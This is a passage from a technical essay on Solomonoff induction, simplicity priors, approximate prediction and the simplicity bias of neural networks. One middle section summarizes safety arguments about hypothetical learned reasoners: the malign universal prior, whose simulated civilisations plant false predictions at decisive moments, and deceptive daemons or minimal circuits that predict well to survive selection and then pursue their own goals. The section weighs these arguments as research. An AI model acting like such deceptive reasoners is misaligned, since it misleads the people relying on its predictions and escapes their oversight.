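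*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weights programs by 2^-L, since a compressor can exploit statistical patterns without weighting programs that way. This seems right. Fabian Falck and colleagues also found direct evidence that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts shouldn't drift on average as it reads more data drawn from its own predictions. The leading language models they tested systematically violated this property.

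### Good on average, bad in rare environments

No trained network will match the mixture perfectly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much prediction error a small gap can cause. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's expected total log loss exceeds the mixture's, on sequences drawn in the same way as the training data. They measure error as the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over all symbols and steps.

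Averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, the network's error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69 × η. But in a single environment whose shortest program has K bits, the error can be of the order of

K + η × 2^K.

If η = 0.01 and K = 30, the imperfect training adds less than 0.01 to the error on average. In the single environment, the exact mixture's error is at most about 21, but the term η × 2^K is about 10.7 million. A 30-bit program would be only about 11 instructions long in the language that Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

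To show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, Li and Teng construct a predictor that is excellent except in one place:

1. Choose an environment that always prints the same sequence, and whose opening symbols have a probability of only about 2^-30 under the mixture.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere, with one exception. After those opening symbols, give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next N steps of the sequence.
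3. On sequences drawn from the mixture, the opening occurs about once in a billion times. Each altered prediction costs at most 1 bit, so the average cost is at most N × 2^-30 bits.
4. With a budget of 0.01 bits, N can be about 10.7 million.
5. In the chosen environment, the opening always occurs. The predictor therefore makes 10.7 million uninformed guesses, each with a squared error of 1/2, for a total of about 5.4 million.

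The environments in the proof are simple. Each prints m ones, a zero, m bits without any pattern, and then zeros forever. A person would predict the zeros after seeing a few dozen of them, but the constructed predictor keeps guessing for millions of steps. The average loss hardly changes because few sequences start with those bits. In a training set of 64 million sequences, an opening with a probability of 2^-30 has about a 6% chance of appearing at all.

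The construction describes the worst predictor with a given η, and an actual network may do much better. It was trained on many sequences that end in a long run of zeros, and it would probably generalize from them to a sequence with a new opening. But we can't confirm this from the average loss, which would be almost the same if it didn't.

By the same arithmetic, a network could achieve a low average loss without breaking any cryptography. The 2,000-bit pseudorandom generator from earlier has a weight of about 2^-2000. If a network learns nothing about it and loses a million bits on its output, that adds only about 2^-2000 × 1,000,000 bits to η, which is too little for any training run to detect.

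Changing the universal machine can also increase the loss more for an approximate predictor than for the exact mixture. With the exact mixture, a translator of c bits adds at most about c bits of loss. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng can only guarantee an average error on the order of c + 4^c × η under the new machine's weights. With η = 0.01 and a 20-bit translator, the second term is about 11 billion. This is an upper limit, but it suggests that the choice of sampler matters much more for a trained network than one would expect from the invariance theorem.

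A designer who knows which environments matter can include more of them in the training data. If a fraction λ of the data comes from a chosen family, the penalty averaged over that family is on the order of log2(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. With λ = 1% and η = 0.01, this is about 8. But an agent may end up in situations that nobody thought to include, perhaps through its own choices. If the training data came from agents that always pressed the button, an agent that waits will produce histories the network was never trained to predict.

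### Environment models written as code

A language model can also help with the search without making the predictions itself, by reading the agent's record and writing candidate environment models as ordinary code. A computer then runs each candidate on the recorded actions, and if the output doesn't match the recorded observations, it discards the candidate or returns it for repair. For the lamp, a language model might propose both program A and program B, which fit the record equally well until the agent waits.

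Code still works at step 257, a person can read it, and an agent can use it to plan. In 2024 Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis built WorldCoder, an agent that writes its model of the environment as a Python program and revises it as it gains experience. In simple grid worlds, it needed less experience than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. In the same year, Nicola Dainese and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 18 environments for testing models written as code. Their system searches a tree of possible programs, using a language model at each point to write more code, improve a program or fix an error. Solomonoff induction would average over all the programs that fit the data, but neither system does.

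Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, do average over several candidates, although theirs are rules in words instead of code. Their test was Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which one has to infer how a small coloured grid changes from a few examples. The language model GPT-4, now several generations old, proposed six rules for each puzzle. Each rule then received a score:

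score = simplicity × share of squares it predicts correctly.

The simplicity score runs from 1 for the shortest of the six descriptions to 0 for the longest. Using this score spread the probability more evenly over the candidates than a standard Bayesian average that ignores length, which Barber and colleagues count as an advantage.

But the even spread comes from the scoring formula, not Solomonoff's prior. Suppose three rules take 20, 30 and 40 words and fit the examples equally well. The formula gives the first twice the score of the second and gives the third zero. Under Solomonoff's prior, even if each word counted as only one bit, the first would have 1,024 times the weight of the second and about a million times the weight of the third, and no rule would have zero weight. The formula also keeps rules that get some squares wrong, while Solomonoff induction eliminates a deterministic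 program at its first mistake.

A language model that has read the record can also write a program that merely copies it. Fitting the record then proves little, because the Occam bound holds only for candidates chosen before seeing the data. Testing the candidates on new observations solves this problem. For six candidates and independent examples, the bound requires about 870 correct predictions to keep the chance below 1 in 1,000 that any candidate passes the test but errs on more than 1% of cases. For all programs of up to 100 bits, the figure was 7,700. A short list of candidates therefore reduces both the data and the time needed, provided that it includes the right program. Barber and colleagues point out that no scoring method can recover a program that isn't on the list.

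### How much time a guide can save

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, calculate what a learned guide is worth when a computer can check each candidate solution. If the guide assigns probabilities to candidates, and the search divides its time among them accordingly, then

search time ≈ running time of the solution / probability the guide gives it.

When the simplicity prior guides the search, the solution's probability is 2^-L, and the formula gives Levin's 2^L × T. Training raises the probability of solutions that resemble past ones, much as Schmidhuber's solver did by reusing stored programs. If the training data shares I bits of information with the solution, the search becomes 2^I times faster. A hint in the prompt has the same effect, so ten relevant bits make the search about a thousand times faster.

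Suppose the right environment model is 100 bits long. Trying every program of that length at 10^18 a second would take about 40,000 years. If past experience supplies 60 of the bits, about 10^12 candidates remain, and the search would take about a microsecond. But a language model writes candidates much more slowly. At one a second, 10^12 candidates would take about 35,000 years. If the language model writes 1,000 candidates, it is likely to find the right program only if it already assigns that program a probability of around 1/1,000 or more. This means that training must have supplied all but about ten of the bits before the search begins.

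Achille and Soatto also show that the saving can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If the past tasks and the new one all come from a process with a 50-bit description, the past tasks can save at most about 50 bits of search, however many there are. If the tasks come from the universal prior, the limit is close to zero, because that prior has a very short description and two tasks drawn from it almost never share much information.

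The limit counts only information that even a guide with unlimited computing time would lack, so it doesn't contradict the successes of networks trained on random programs. Training also lets a network with limited time store the results of computations that it couldn't repeat for each prediction. For example, the rules of chess determine the value of every position, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would learn nothing from the engine's scores, but training on those scores made the chess network a strong player.

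For human text, the limit on shared information may keep rising. Measurements suggest that the information shared by two neighbouring passages grows roughly as the 0.8th power of their length. Achille and Soatto attribute this growth to an endless supply of facts, a few of which come up constantly and most of which come up rarely. If that is right, more training data will keep speeding up the search, most of all for long solutions.

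Guidance from a trained network can't speed up the search for information unrelated to past data, such as a generator's random key or the code of a combination lock, unless the agent's observations reveal it piece by piece.

A guide can also make the search slower. Its probabilities add up to at most 1, so raising some means lowering others. If it gives the right program a probability of 2^-150 where the simplicity prior gave 2^-100, the search takes 2^50 times as long, or about 10^15 times. A designer can protect against this by giving half the time to plain Levin search. The search then takes at most twice as long as it would without a guide, but for the 100-bit program that limit is still 80,000 years.

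## Should a learner with limited computation end up with the shortest model?

Under the simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. A 100-bit program therefore starts out 2^20 (about a million) times heavier than a 120-bit program. If both give every observation the same probability, that ratio never changes.

Data can reverse the order only if the predictions differ. Suppose A gives each true observation a probability of 0.9 and B gives it a probability of 1. Each observation then multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and leaves B's unchanged, so B overtakes A after 132 observations, because 0.9^132 is just below 2^-20. After 264, B's weight is about a million times A's. If A gave each observation a probability of 0.99, B would need about 1,380 observations to overtake it.

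A longer program has to make up for its extra bits with better predictions. If it can't, the learner should prefer the shorter one. But this assumes the learner can weigh every program. If its computation is limited, the shorter program may be too slow to run, or the learner may never find it.

### Slow programs and fast ones

Suppose A needs 2^40 steps for each prediction and B needs 2^15. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, A takes about 18 minutes and B about 33 microseconds. If we add the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length, as some speed priors do, A scores 100 + 40 = 140 and B scores 120 + 15 = 135. B's prior weight is then 32 times A's, instead of about a millionth of it.

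Yet people accept physical laws that take a great deal of computation to simulate. The known methods for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer generally take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles, and few physicists count this as evidence against the theory. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes a similar point about evolution, saying that we compare it with rival theories by the complexity of the theory itself and ignore the approximations we need to work out its consequences.

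A learner can believe one theory and compute with another. Suppose A is the exact law and B is a fast approximation that gives each true observation a probability of only 0.9. Even if B starts out 32 times as probable as A, A becomes more probable after 33 observations. Running A on those observations takes about ten hours, but the learner can do this once, conclude that A is true, and still use B whenever it needs an answer within a second. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, wants a limited learner to work this way. It should still "believe in the laws of physics" when its best usable model of a complicated situation doesn't refer to them.

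Manfred also shows how an approximation can compete within Solomonoff induction, which eliminates a deterministic program at its first mistake. We can make an approximate program exact by attaching a list of its errors. Suppose it gets 1% of a million bits wrong. If we divide the data into blocks of 1,000 bits, each error's position within its block takes about 10 bits, so the 10,000 errors take about 100,000 bits, plus about 3,000 for the number of errors in each block. The corrected program is still far shorter than a stored copy of the data, but an exact theory is shorter still unless it is more than about 103,000 bits longer than the uncorrected program. This margin grows as data accumulate because the list of errors gets longer.

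A penalty on the logarithm of running time penalizes A by 25 bits more than B, but A can make up for this by predicting better. A strict limit of 2^30 steps excludes A however well it predicts. Another commenter on Wyeth's post points out that strict limits usually exclude our own universe, because simulating it exactly takes too much computation. A learner with such a limit can then find only approximations, even if a short exact theory exists.

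A reader of *Solomonoff induction*, a page on the reference website Arbital, asked what evidence favours program length over other measures, such as speed. The reply relied on dominance, the argument that any better computable method is already in the mixture and will eventually receive most of the weight. That is a good answer for the ideal learner, but a learner with limited computation has to choose its measure before it searches.

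### What a search can reach

A learner can't use a program it hasn't found. Levin search would reach B before A, but it could need about 2^135 steps. At 10^18 steps a second, that would take more than a million billion years.

Suppose a third program, C, predicts as well as B but is 300 bits long, made up of 30 parts of 10 bits each. Each correct part improves the predictions a little, whatever the other parts contain. A search that tries all 1,024 versions of each part and keeps the best needs only 30,720 trials. If A and B predict nothing useful until every bit is right, the same search can't build them part by part. The learner then ends up with C, the longest of the three, which may also run slower than B.

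C can still be a good model. The Occam bound requires about 21,500 independent examples for programs of up to 300 bits, compared with 7,700 for 100 bits. It applies no matter how the search found the program. So a learner that accepts longer programs needs more data but avoids an impossible search.

A learner with limited computation often can't fit real data exactly. Manfred imagines a Solomonoff-style predictor that runs on the largest supercomputer and is given 50 years of stock prices. It would run out of time before finding any useful program that reproduces the prices exactly, because such programs are extremely rare. Successful methods discard part of the data by smoothing it or by treating what they can't predict as noise. This changes the task as well as the search, since the shortest program for a smoothed price curve may look nothing like the shortest program for the original prices.

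The programs a learner can reach therefore depend on how it searches and on whether partial progress toward a program improves its predictions. Neural networks are the main practical case, and experiments on them test whether training happens to reach simple models.

### Many long programs against one short one

Even without limits on time or search, the shortest program alone doesn't determine the prediction. If 2^25 different programs of 120 bits all make the same predictions as B, their combined weight is 2^25 × 2^-120 = 2^-95. That is 32 times the weight of A, even though A is 20 bits shorter than each of them. A learner that picked one program at random in proportion to weight would choose one of them 97% of the time. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* includes this effect in its definition by weighting a hypothesis by the probability of sampling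 it, instead of by its shortest encoding.

Under the exact prior, it makes less difference than it seems to whether a learner counts every program that prints a string or only the shortest. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the combined weight of all programs that print a string x and then stop is at most a constant times 2^-K(x), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The main idea is a counting argument. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^95 strings, for example, can have a combined weight of 2^-95 or more. One program can run all the others in parallel, list these strings as it finds them, and pick out x by its place on the list, which takes about 95 bits. So if many long programs that print the same string have a large combined weight, a short program prints it too.

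However, that short program may take an astronomically long time to find the string on its list. If a learner considers only fast programs, there may be millions of fast 120-bit programs that make the same predictions and no fast 95-bit program that also makes them. The number of programs that make each prediction then matters, as well as the length of the shortest one.

### Short programs that contain reasoners

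A short program that fits the data may be too slow to run or too hard to find, and Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that it could also be dangerous. He called the universal prior malign because some of its short programs may contain intelligent beings who predict our observations well in order to influence us.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a detailed version of the argument:

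1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read out one cell might take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. The simplicity prior doesn't penalise running time, so intelligent life has time to evolve in such a universe and take control of much of it.
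3. Its inhabitants discover that their universe has a short program. They work out where a simple program would probably read its output, perhaps from a cell that was alive at the start.
4. They look for other worlds in which somebody uses the universal prior to make important decisions, and write that person's observations at the chosen place. The program now predicts the observations correctly and keeps its weight.
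5. At a decisive moment, they write a false prediction that leads the user to act as they want.

The honest alternative is a program that simulates our universe and reads out the user's camera. This isn't obviously shorter than a program with a second civilisation in it, because the honest program has to specify where the camera is. As Wyeth explains, Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a computer or a robot, so the source could also be a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The other civilisation copies only the observations of decision makers, so its program doesn't have to specify much of this information separately.

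Xu guesses that a civilisation could limit itself to between one in a million and one in a billion versions of the prior, and to one in a thousand decisions. Together, this saves 30 to 40 bits.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of 30 bits. Wei Dai proposed a simple case in which two universes have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions.

| Part of the program | Honest program | Program with the other civilisation |
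|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Starting conditions | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Where to read the output | 400 bits | 370 bits |
| Total | 1,450 bits | 1,420 bits |

The second program has about a billion times more weight. As with A and B, observations that both programs predict equally well never change this ratio. The user would learn which program was right only when the civilisation wrote its false prediction.

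The error bound still holds, but it gives little protection. The honest program has about a billionth of the weight, so from then on the mixture can lose at most about 30 bits more than that program does. That allows thirty predictions that give the truth a probability of one half, or one that gives it a probability of one in a billion. A reviewer of Xu's post argues that such programs must lose their influence given enough data. Another commenter replies that they could limit their false predictions to important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. The problem largely disappears if the user can check each such decision and recover from a mistake.

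### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts well needs no extra code to turn against the user later, because its inhabitants choose to do so to further their goals, and those goals arise from the same simple rules as the inhabitants. Xu offers this as a reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well.

The inhabitants also can't observe which part of their universe the program reads. Xu replies that they could write to many likely places at once, and that the simplest places have most of the weight. This makes the plan possible, but they waste effort on every wrong guess and never find out whether any guess was right.

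The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Beings inside a program can affect the universal prior, but because it is uncomputable, they can't calculate their effect on it or simulate anyone who calculates it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical approximation, but that approximation would favour fast programs. It would give the beings hardly any weight, because a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it makes its first prediction is extremely slow.

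A commenter answers that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will choose between the experts, and can exploit this without simulating the government. That is a fair point, but the expert knows a lot about governments, while the beings would have to predict particular decisions in a world they have never seen, well enough to match a long record of observations exactly.

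Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but he lists many conditions the other universe must meet. It has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, and supply enough computing power for the simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with other civilisations trying to do the same. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The argument remains informal. LessWrong's tag page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025.

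David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), accepts that a predictor could be misled but blames the way people would use it. A predictor that believes it is probably in a simulation will report what the simulators are likely to show it. But a decision usually matters far more outside a simulation than inside one. Suppose the odds are a billion to one that an agent is in a simulation, but its choice affects a trillion times as much if it isn't. The real world then counts for a thousand times as much in the agent's expected value, so the agent should act as if it were there. This reasoning doesn't protect a user who ignores consequences and asks only for the most probable observation.

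For a learner with limited computation, the objection about speed seems the strongest. Such a learner couldn't run a program that contains a civilisation, and would be unlikely to find one. It might still conclude by reasoning that it is in a simulation, as a person can. But the conclusion would then come from an argument it could examine and reject, rather than from its prior.

### Would a time penalty remove the problem?

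A penalty on the logarithm of running time alone might not be enough. If the other universe has to run for 10^60 steps, the penalty is only about 199 bits, or 25 bytes, while Xu estimates that the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. The learner would prefer a fast honest model only if that model's length plus its own running-time penalty was at most 199 bits more than the length of the slow malign model. This isn't guaranteed, because fast approximations often need more code.

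A strict time limit would exclude any program that has to wait for life to evolve, but a program might contain a reasoner directly, without a universe around it. If we search for an algorithm that has predicted well so far, we may get a reasoner that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive the search. It may later pursue its own goals in ways that harm us. Christiano called such a reasoner a daemon, and in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) he asked whether one could appear even in the smallest circuit that does the job. Every operation in a circuit needs its own gate, so the smallest circuit has no room for unnecessary computation.

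Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that if the fastest search procedure yields a deceptive model on some task, a smallest circuit can contain one too. His argument concerns tasks in which the circuit has to search for a model and then use it, where the fastest search doesn't produce the fastest model. Suppose a quick search takes 1,000 steps and finds a model that runs in 100, while a thorough search takes 5,000 steps and finds one that runs in 50. Searching and then running the model takes 1,100 steps with the quick search and 5,050 with the thorough one, so the quick search is faster overall. But the model it finds uses 50 more steps than necessary, and some of these could serve the model's own goals.

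This shows that a time penalty doesn't always rule out deceptive models, but not that they would be common under one. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that penalising both time and length generally works against them, and its author doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof. Either argument might not apply to the systems people train, since *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that it is unclear how speed priors for Turing machines or circuits carry over to neural networks. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations for every prediction, whatever it has learned, so its training gives no direct advantage to a faster model.

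## Do trained neural networks favour simple functions?

The loss in ordinary training measures only how well a network predicts, not how simple or fast it is. A large network can fit the same data with an enormous number of different functions. If training still tends to find simple ones, something other than the loss must favour them. The main proposal is that this preference comes from the way a network's parameters determine the function it computes.

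### Functions drawn at random

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. (They are unrelated to the weights of programs in a mixture.) Each setting of the weights makes the network compute a function, and many settings can give the same function, so if we choose the weights at random, some functions will come up more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that simple functions come up far more often than complex ones, and that training mostly preserves this bias.

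They sampled a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. For the lamp, the inputs could be the agent's last four actions and the lamp's last three states, and the output could be the lamp's next state. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(88.7 × r). By that formula, the most common function comes up about 1.1% of the time, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

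The common functions were all simple by a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. This method reads a string from left to right and counts how many new pieces it needs when it can copy earlier ones, so 010101... needs few pieces and a random string needs many. Valle Pérez and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect the pattern, a bound that applies to many simple input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × C(f) + b).

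Here C(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it would also hold if every function were equally rare, so the evidence for a bias comes from the sampling.

The bias has an intuitive explanation. When we toss coins to write a program, a short program fixes only the first few tosses and leaves the rest free. Similarly, a function that needs only three units of a wide network lets the other units vary as long as they don't disturb the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and others that makes this more precise by showing that, in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of the space of weights.

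Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network fits the data. If we instead kept drawing random weights until a network fit, the result would be a sample from the Bayesian posterior, where the prior probability of a function is how often random weights produce it. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, approximately samples from this posterior. This is a strong assumption, because gradient descent follows a path through the space of weights and might favour regions that are easy to reach over regions that are large.

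### Weakening the bias on purpose

In early evidence for the proposal, networks had a simplicity bias and generalised well, but nobody could change the bias much, so some other property might have been responsible for the good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using ten-layer networks with an S-shaped response function called tanh. If the random initial weights of such a network are spread widely enough, it becomes chaotic, meaning that a small change in the input can have a large effect on the output. The functions produced by these random weights are then less strongly biased towards simplicity.

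Mingard and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. They used the same kind of function, with seven yes-or-no inputs, and the same Lempel–Ziv measure. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors on them, and then predicted the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set. For each target function, they repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

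| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a spread of 1 | Low error | Poor | Simpler than the target |
| Network with a spread of 8 | Much higher error | Poor | More complex than the target |
| Random choice among all functions that fit | No better than chance | No better than chance | Complex |

The network with a spread of 8 was still considerably biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity C grows roughly as 2^C. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^-C, the two factors cancel, and simple and complex functions are about equally likely as groups. The network with a spread of 1 was close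 to this balance. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8 × C), functions of complexity 100 are, as a group, 2^16 (about 65,000) times as likely as functions of complexity 20, although each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and gave the learners 100 training examples. Once the limit was above the target's complexity, raising it further made the random chooser's error grow in proportion, as expected from the Occam bound. The error of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because it rarely produced the extra functions. In 10,000 samples, all of its fitting functions had complexities of about 70 or less, while those from the network with a spread of 8 had complexities of about 70 or more.

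Mingard and colleagues also tested whether training preserves the prior. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied such chances by the prior to predict how complex the trained networks' functions should be. The prediction matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, for both spreads and for several targets and training-set sizes. They also cite a 2021 comparison by an overlapping group, which found that gradient descent and random sampling agree to a first approximation on many datasets and network designs.

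The bias towards simple functions is not a general feature of neural networks, because it disappears under some initial weights, and the experiment depends on this. But the chaotic setting in which it disappears is unusual. With ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, the spread of the weights barely affects the bias, and Mingard and colleagues regard the network with a spread of 8 as an artificial case.

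The evidence from larger problems is less direct. On MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), greater spread and more layers again led to worse predictions. But these problems are too large for the Bayesian calculation, and Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity, which estimates how densely the boundaries between categories are packed. They acknowledge that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, and think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from such biases.

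### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that an image network can learn to label its training images perfectly even if the labels are random. This is compatible with a strong preference for simplicity, because the proposed bias makes complex functions less likely without ruling them out. No simple function fits random labels, so training has to find a complex one.

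A theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use shows what the bias still implies in this case. Let P be the probability that a random network fits all m training examples. If training draws from the posterior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error rate ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

With 1,000 examples, yes-or-no labels and δ = 1%, the error is at most about 8% if P is 2^-100. For random labels, P averages 2^-1000, because there are 2^1000 ways to label the examples and their probabilities add up to 1. The bound is then about 51%, no better than a coin toss. The same network can therefore have a strong guarantee on structured data even though it has none on random labels.

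A network that must reach zero training error still differs from Solomonoff induction, because it has to memorise any noise in the labels. Solomonoff's mixture includes short programs that treat the labels as coin tosses, so it doesn't have to store them. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, removed the zero-error requirement by training a network with a penalty for the information in its weights. With the real MNIST labels, about half of the total description length was information in the weights. With random labels, the trained weights contained no information, and the network guessed every digit with equal probability.

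### Small weights and short programs

Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. A penalty on large weights doesn't look like a penalty on long programs, but Tiberiu Musat proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two are closely related for one type of network. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed step size. Measure each weight in steps, ignore its sign, raise it to a fixed power p of at least 1, and add up the results. Among all networks that compute a function f, the smallest possible total is approximately

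K(f) / log2 K(f),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The ratio of the two quantities approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof has two parts:

1. A network can be turned into a program by listing its non-zero weights. If there are N of them, the position of each takes about log2 N bits and its value takes only a few more, so the program needs about N × log2 N bits.
2. A program can be turned into a network by storing its bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large table. A small circuit reads the table, and the rest of the network runs the stored program.

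For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. But the approximation improves slowly, and at that size the table in Musat's construction would have about 375,000.

The theorem assumes a looped transformer, which applies the same block of computation repeatedly and gains one memory position at each step, so it can run any program for as long as necessary. Its weights have fixed precision, but its intermediate calculations are exact. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which pass their input once through a fixed number of layers. For such networks, Musat points to related results, including one by Arthur Jacot that connects a different norm to the size of the smallest circuit.

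Musat also shows that, with a suitable penalty on the weights, the best possible training result compresses the data about as well as the best single program under the simplicity prior. The right penalty strength depends on the logarithm of the shortest description's length. A guess at this length that is wrong by a factor of two changes the logarithm by only 1, so a rough guess is enough for long descriptions.

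All of this concerns the best possible network, and Musat doesn't address whether gradient descent finds it. No training procedure can find it for every function, because such a procedure would give us good estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general. The network with the smallest weights can also be very slow. For the list of ten thousand chess results, it might have to loop through an exhaustive search, just as the shortest program would. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the simple penalty on weights with a training objective derived from asymptotically optimal codes for transformers, but the problem of finding the objective's minimum remains.

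The theorem doesn't explain the bias of random networks either. Musat considered what happens when every weight of an ever larger looped network is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs.

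### Compressing data block by block

Compression provides evidence about networks trained in practice. A fair measure of compressed size has to include the bits needed to describe the network, and writing out its weights takes far too many. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, while the 50,000 labels of the CIFAR-10 training set take only 166,000 bits without any model.

Blier and Ollivier avoided this cost with prequential coding, the same block-by-block method that appears in the theorem linking prediction to compression. A sender and a receiver both have the images, and only the sender has the labels:

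1. The sender transmits the first few labels without compression.
2. Both sides train identical networks on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next block of labels, and the receiver uses the same predictions to decode it.
4. Both sides retrain on the larger set and continue.

The sender doesn't have to send any weights, because the receiver can reproduce them. The total message length is the sum of the losses on data the network hadn't yet seen, so memorising old labels doesn't shorten it.

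| Labels | No model | Prequential code | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199,000 bits | 4,100 bits (2%) | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 166,000 bits | 45,300 bits (27%) | 93.3% |

Two other methods did much worse. Penalising the information in the weights gave codes of 22,200 bits on MNIST and 89,000 on CIFAR-10, and codes based on compressed copies of the weights were longer than the uncompressed labels. A network with many parameters can thus have a short description, provided it specifies how to train the network.

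Researchers now use the same idea to estimate how much information a language model contains. They take the length of the prequential code and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the data if the final model were already known. Suppose a model has an average loss of 8 bits per symbol on the first 1,000 symbols, 5 on the next 9,000 and 4 on the next 90,000, for a total of 413,000 bits. If the final model averages 3.5 bits per symbol on the same data, or 350,000 bits in total, the model is estimated to contain 63,000 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the training curve and the final loss. An exact calculation would require training a new network after every example, so *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) retrains from scratch only at the start of each block, with blocks that grow exponentially longer.

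*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) used the area under the curve to compute a prequential bound on the information in Pythia, a family of open language models. The bound grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Counting parameters gave a tighter bound for the Pythia models, but the paper projects that the prequential bound would become tighter at around 30 billion parameters. If this trend continues, the largest models contain much less information than their size suggests.

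The subtraction is only a heuristic, because the code describes the data and the model together. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends it as a crude starting point. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives it a firmer basis by proving that the difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. However, the theorem measures that length with a code adapted to the training procedure, so weights that the procedure often produces have short descriptions.

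Both kinds of estimate are probably too high. *Requential Coding* (2026) explains that codes for the weights include bits for capacity that training never fills, while a prequential code has to reproduce the exact training data, however little the model learned from it. Its own method uses model-generated training data.

Prequential codes come with a running time, which is an advantage for a learner with limited computation. Decoding takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, or about 10^20 operations for a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The code's length is therefore an upper bound on a time-bounded complexity as well as on K. Compression shows that a network has found structure in the data, but not how much simpler the best model would be. For example, we can't tell from the 4,100 bits for MNIST whether a 400-bit description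 exists.

### Simple by which measure?

Mingard and colleagues treat Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest there may be fruitful links to Solomonoff induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg objects to this step because every computable learner favours what is simple under some code. He writes that a resemblance between a network's prior and the code of a popular compression program is interesting and possibly significant, but doesn't make that prior a proxy for Solomonoff's.

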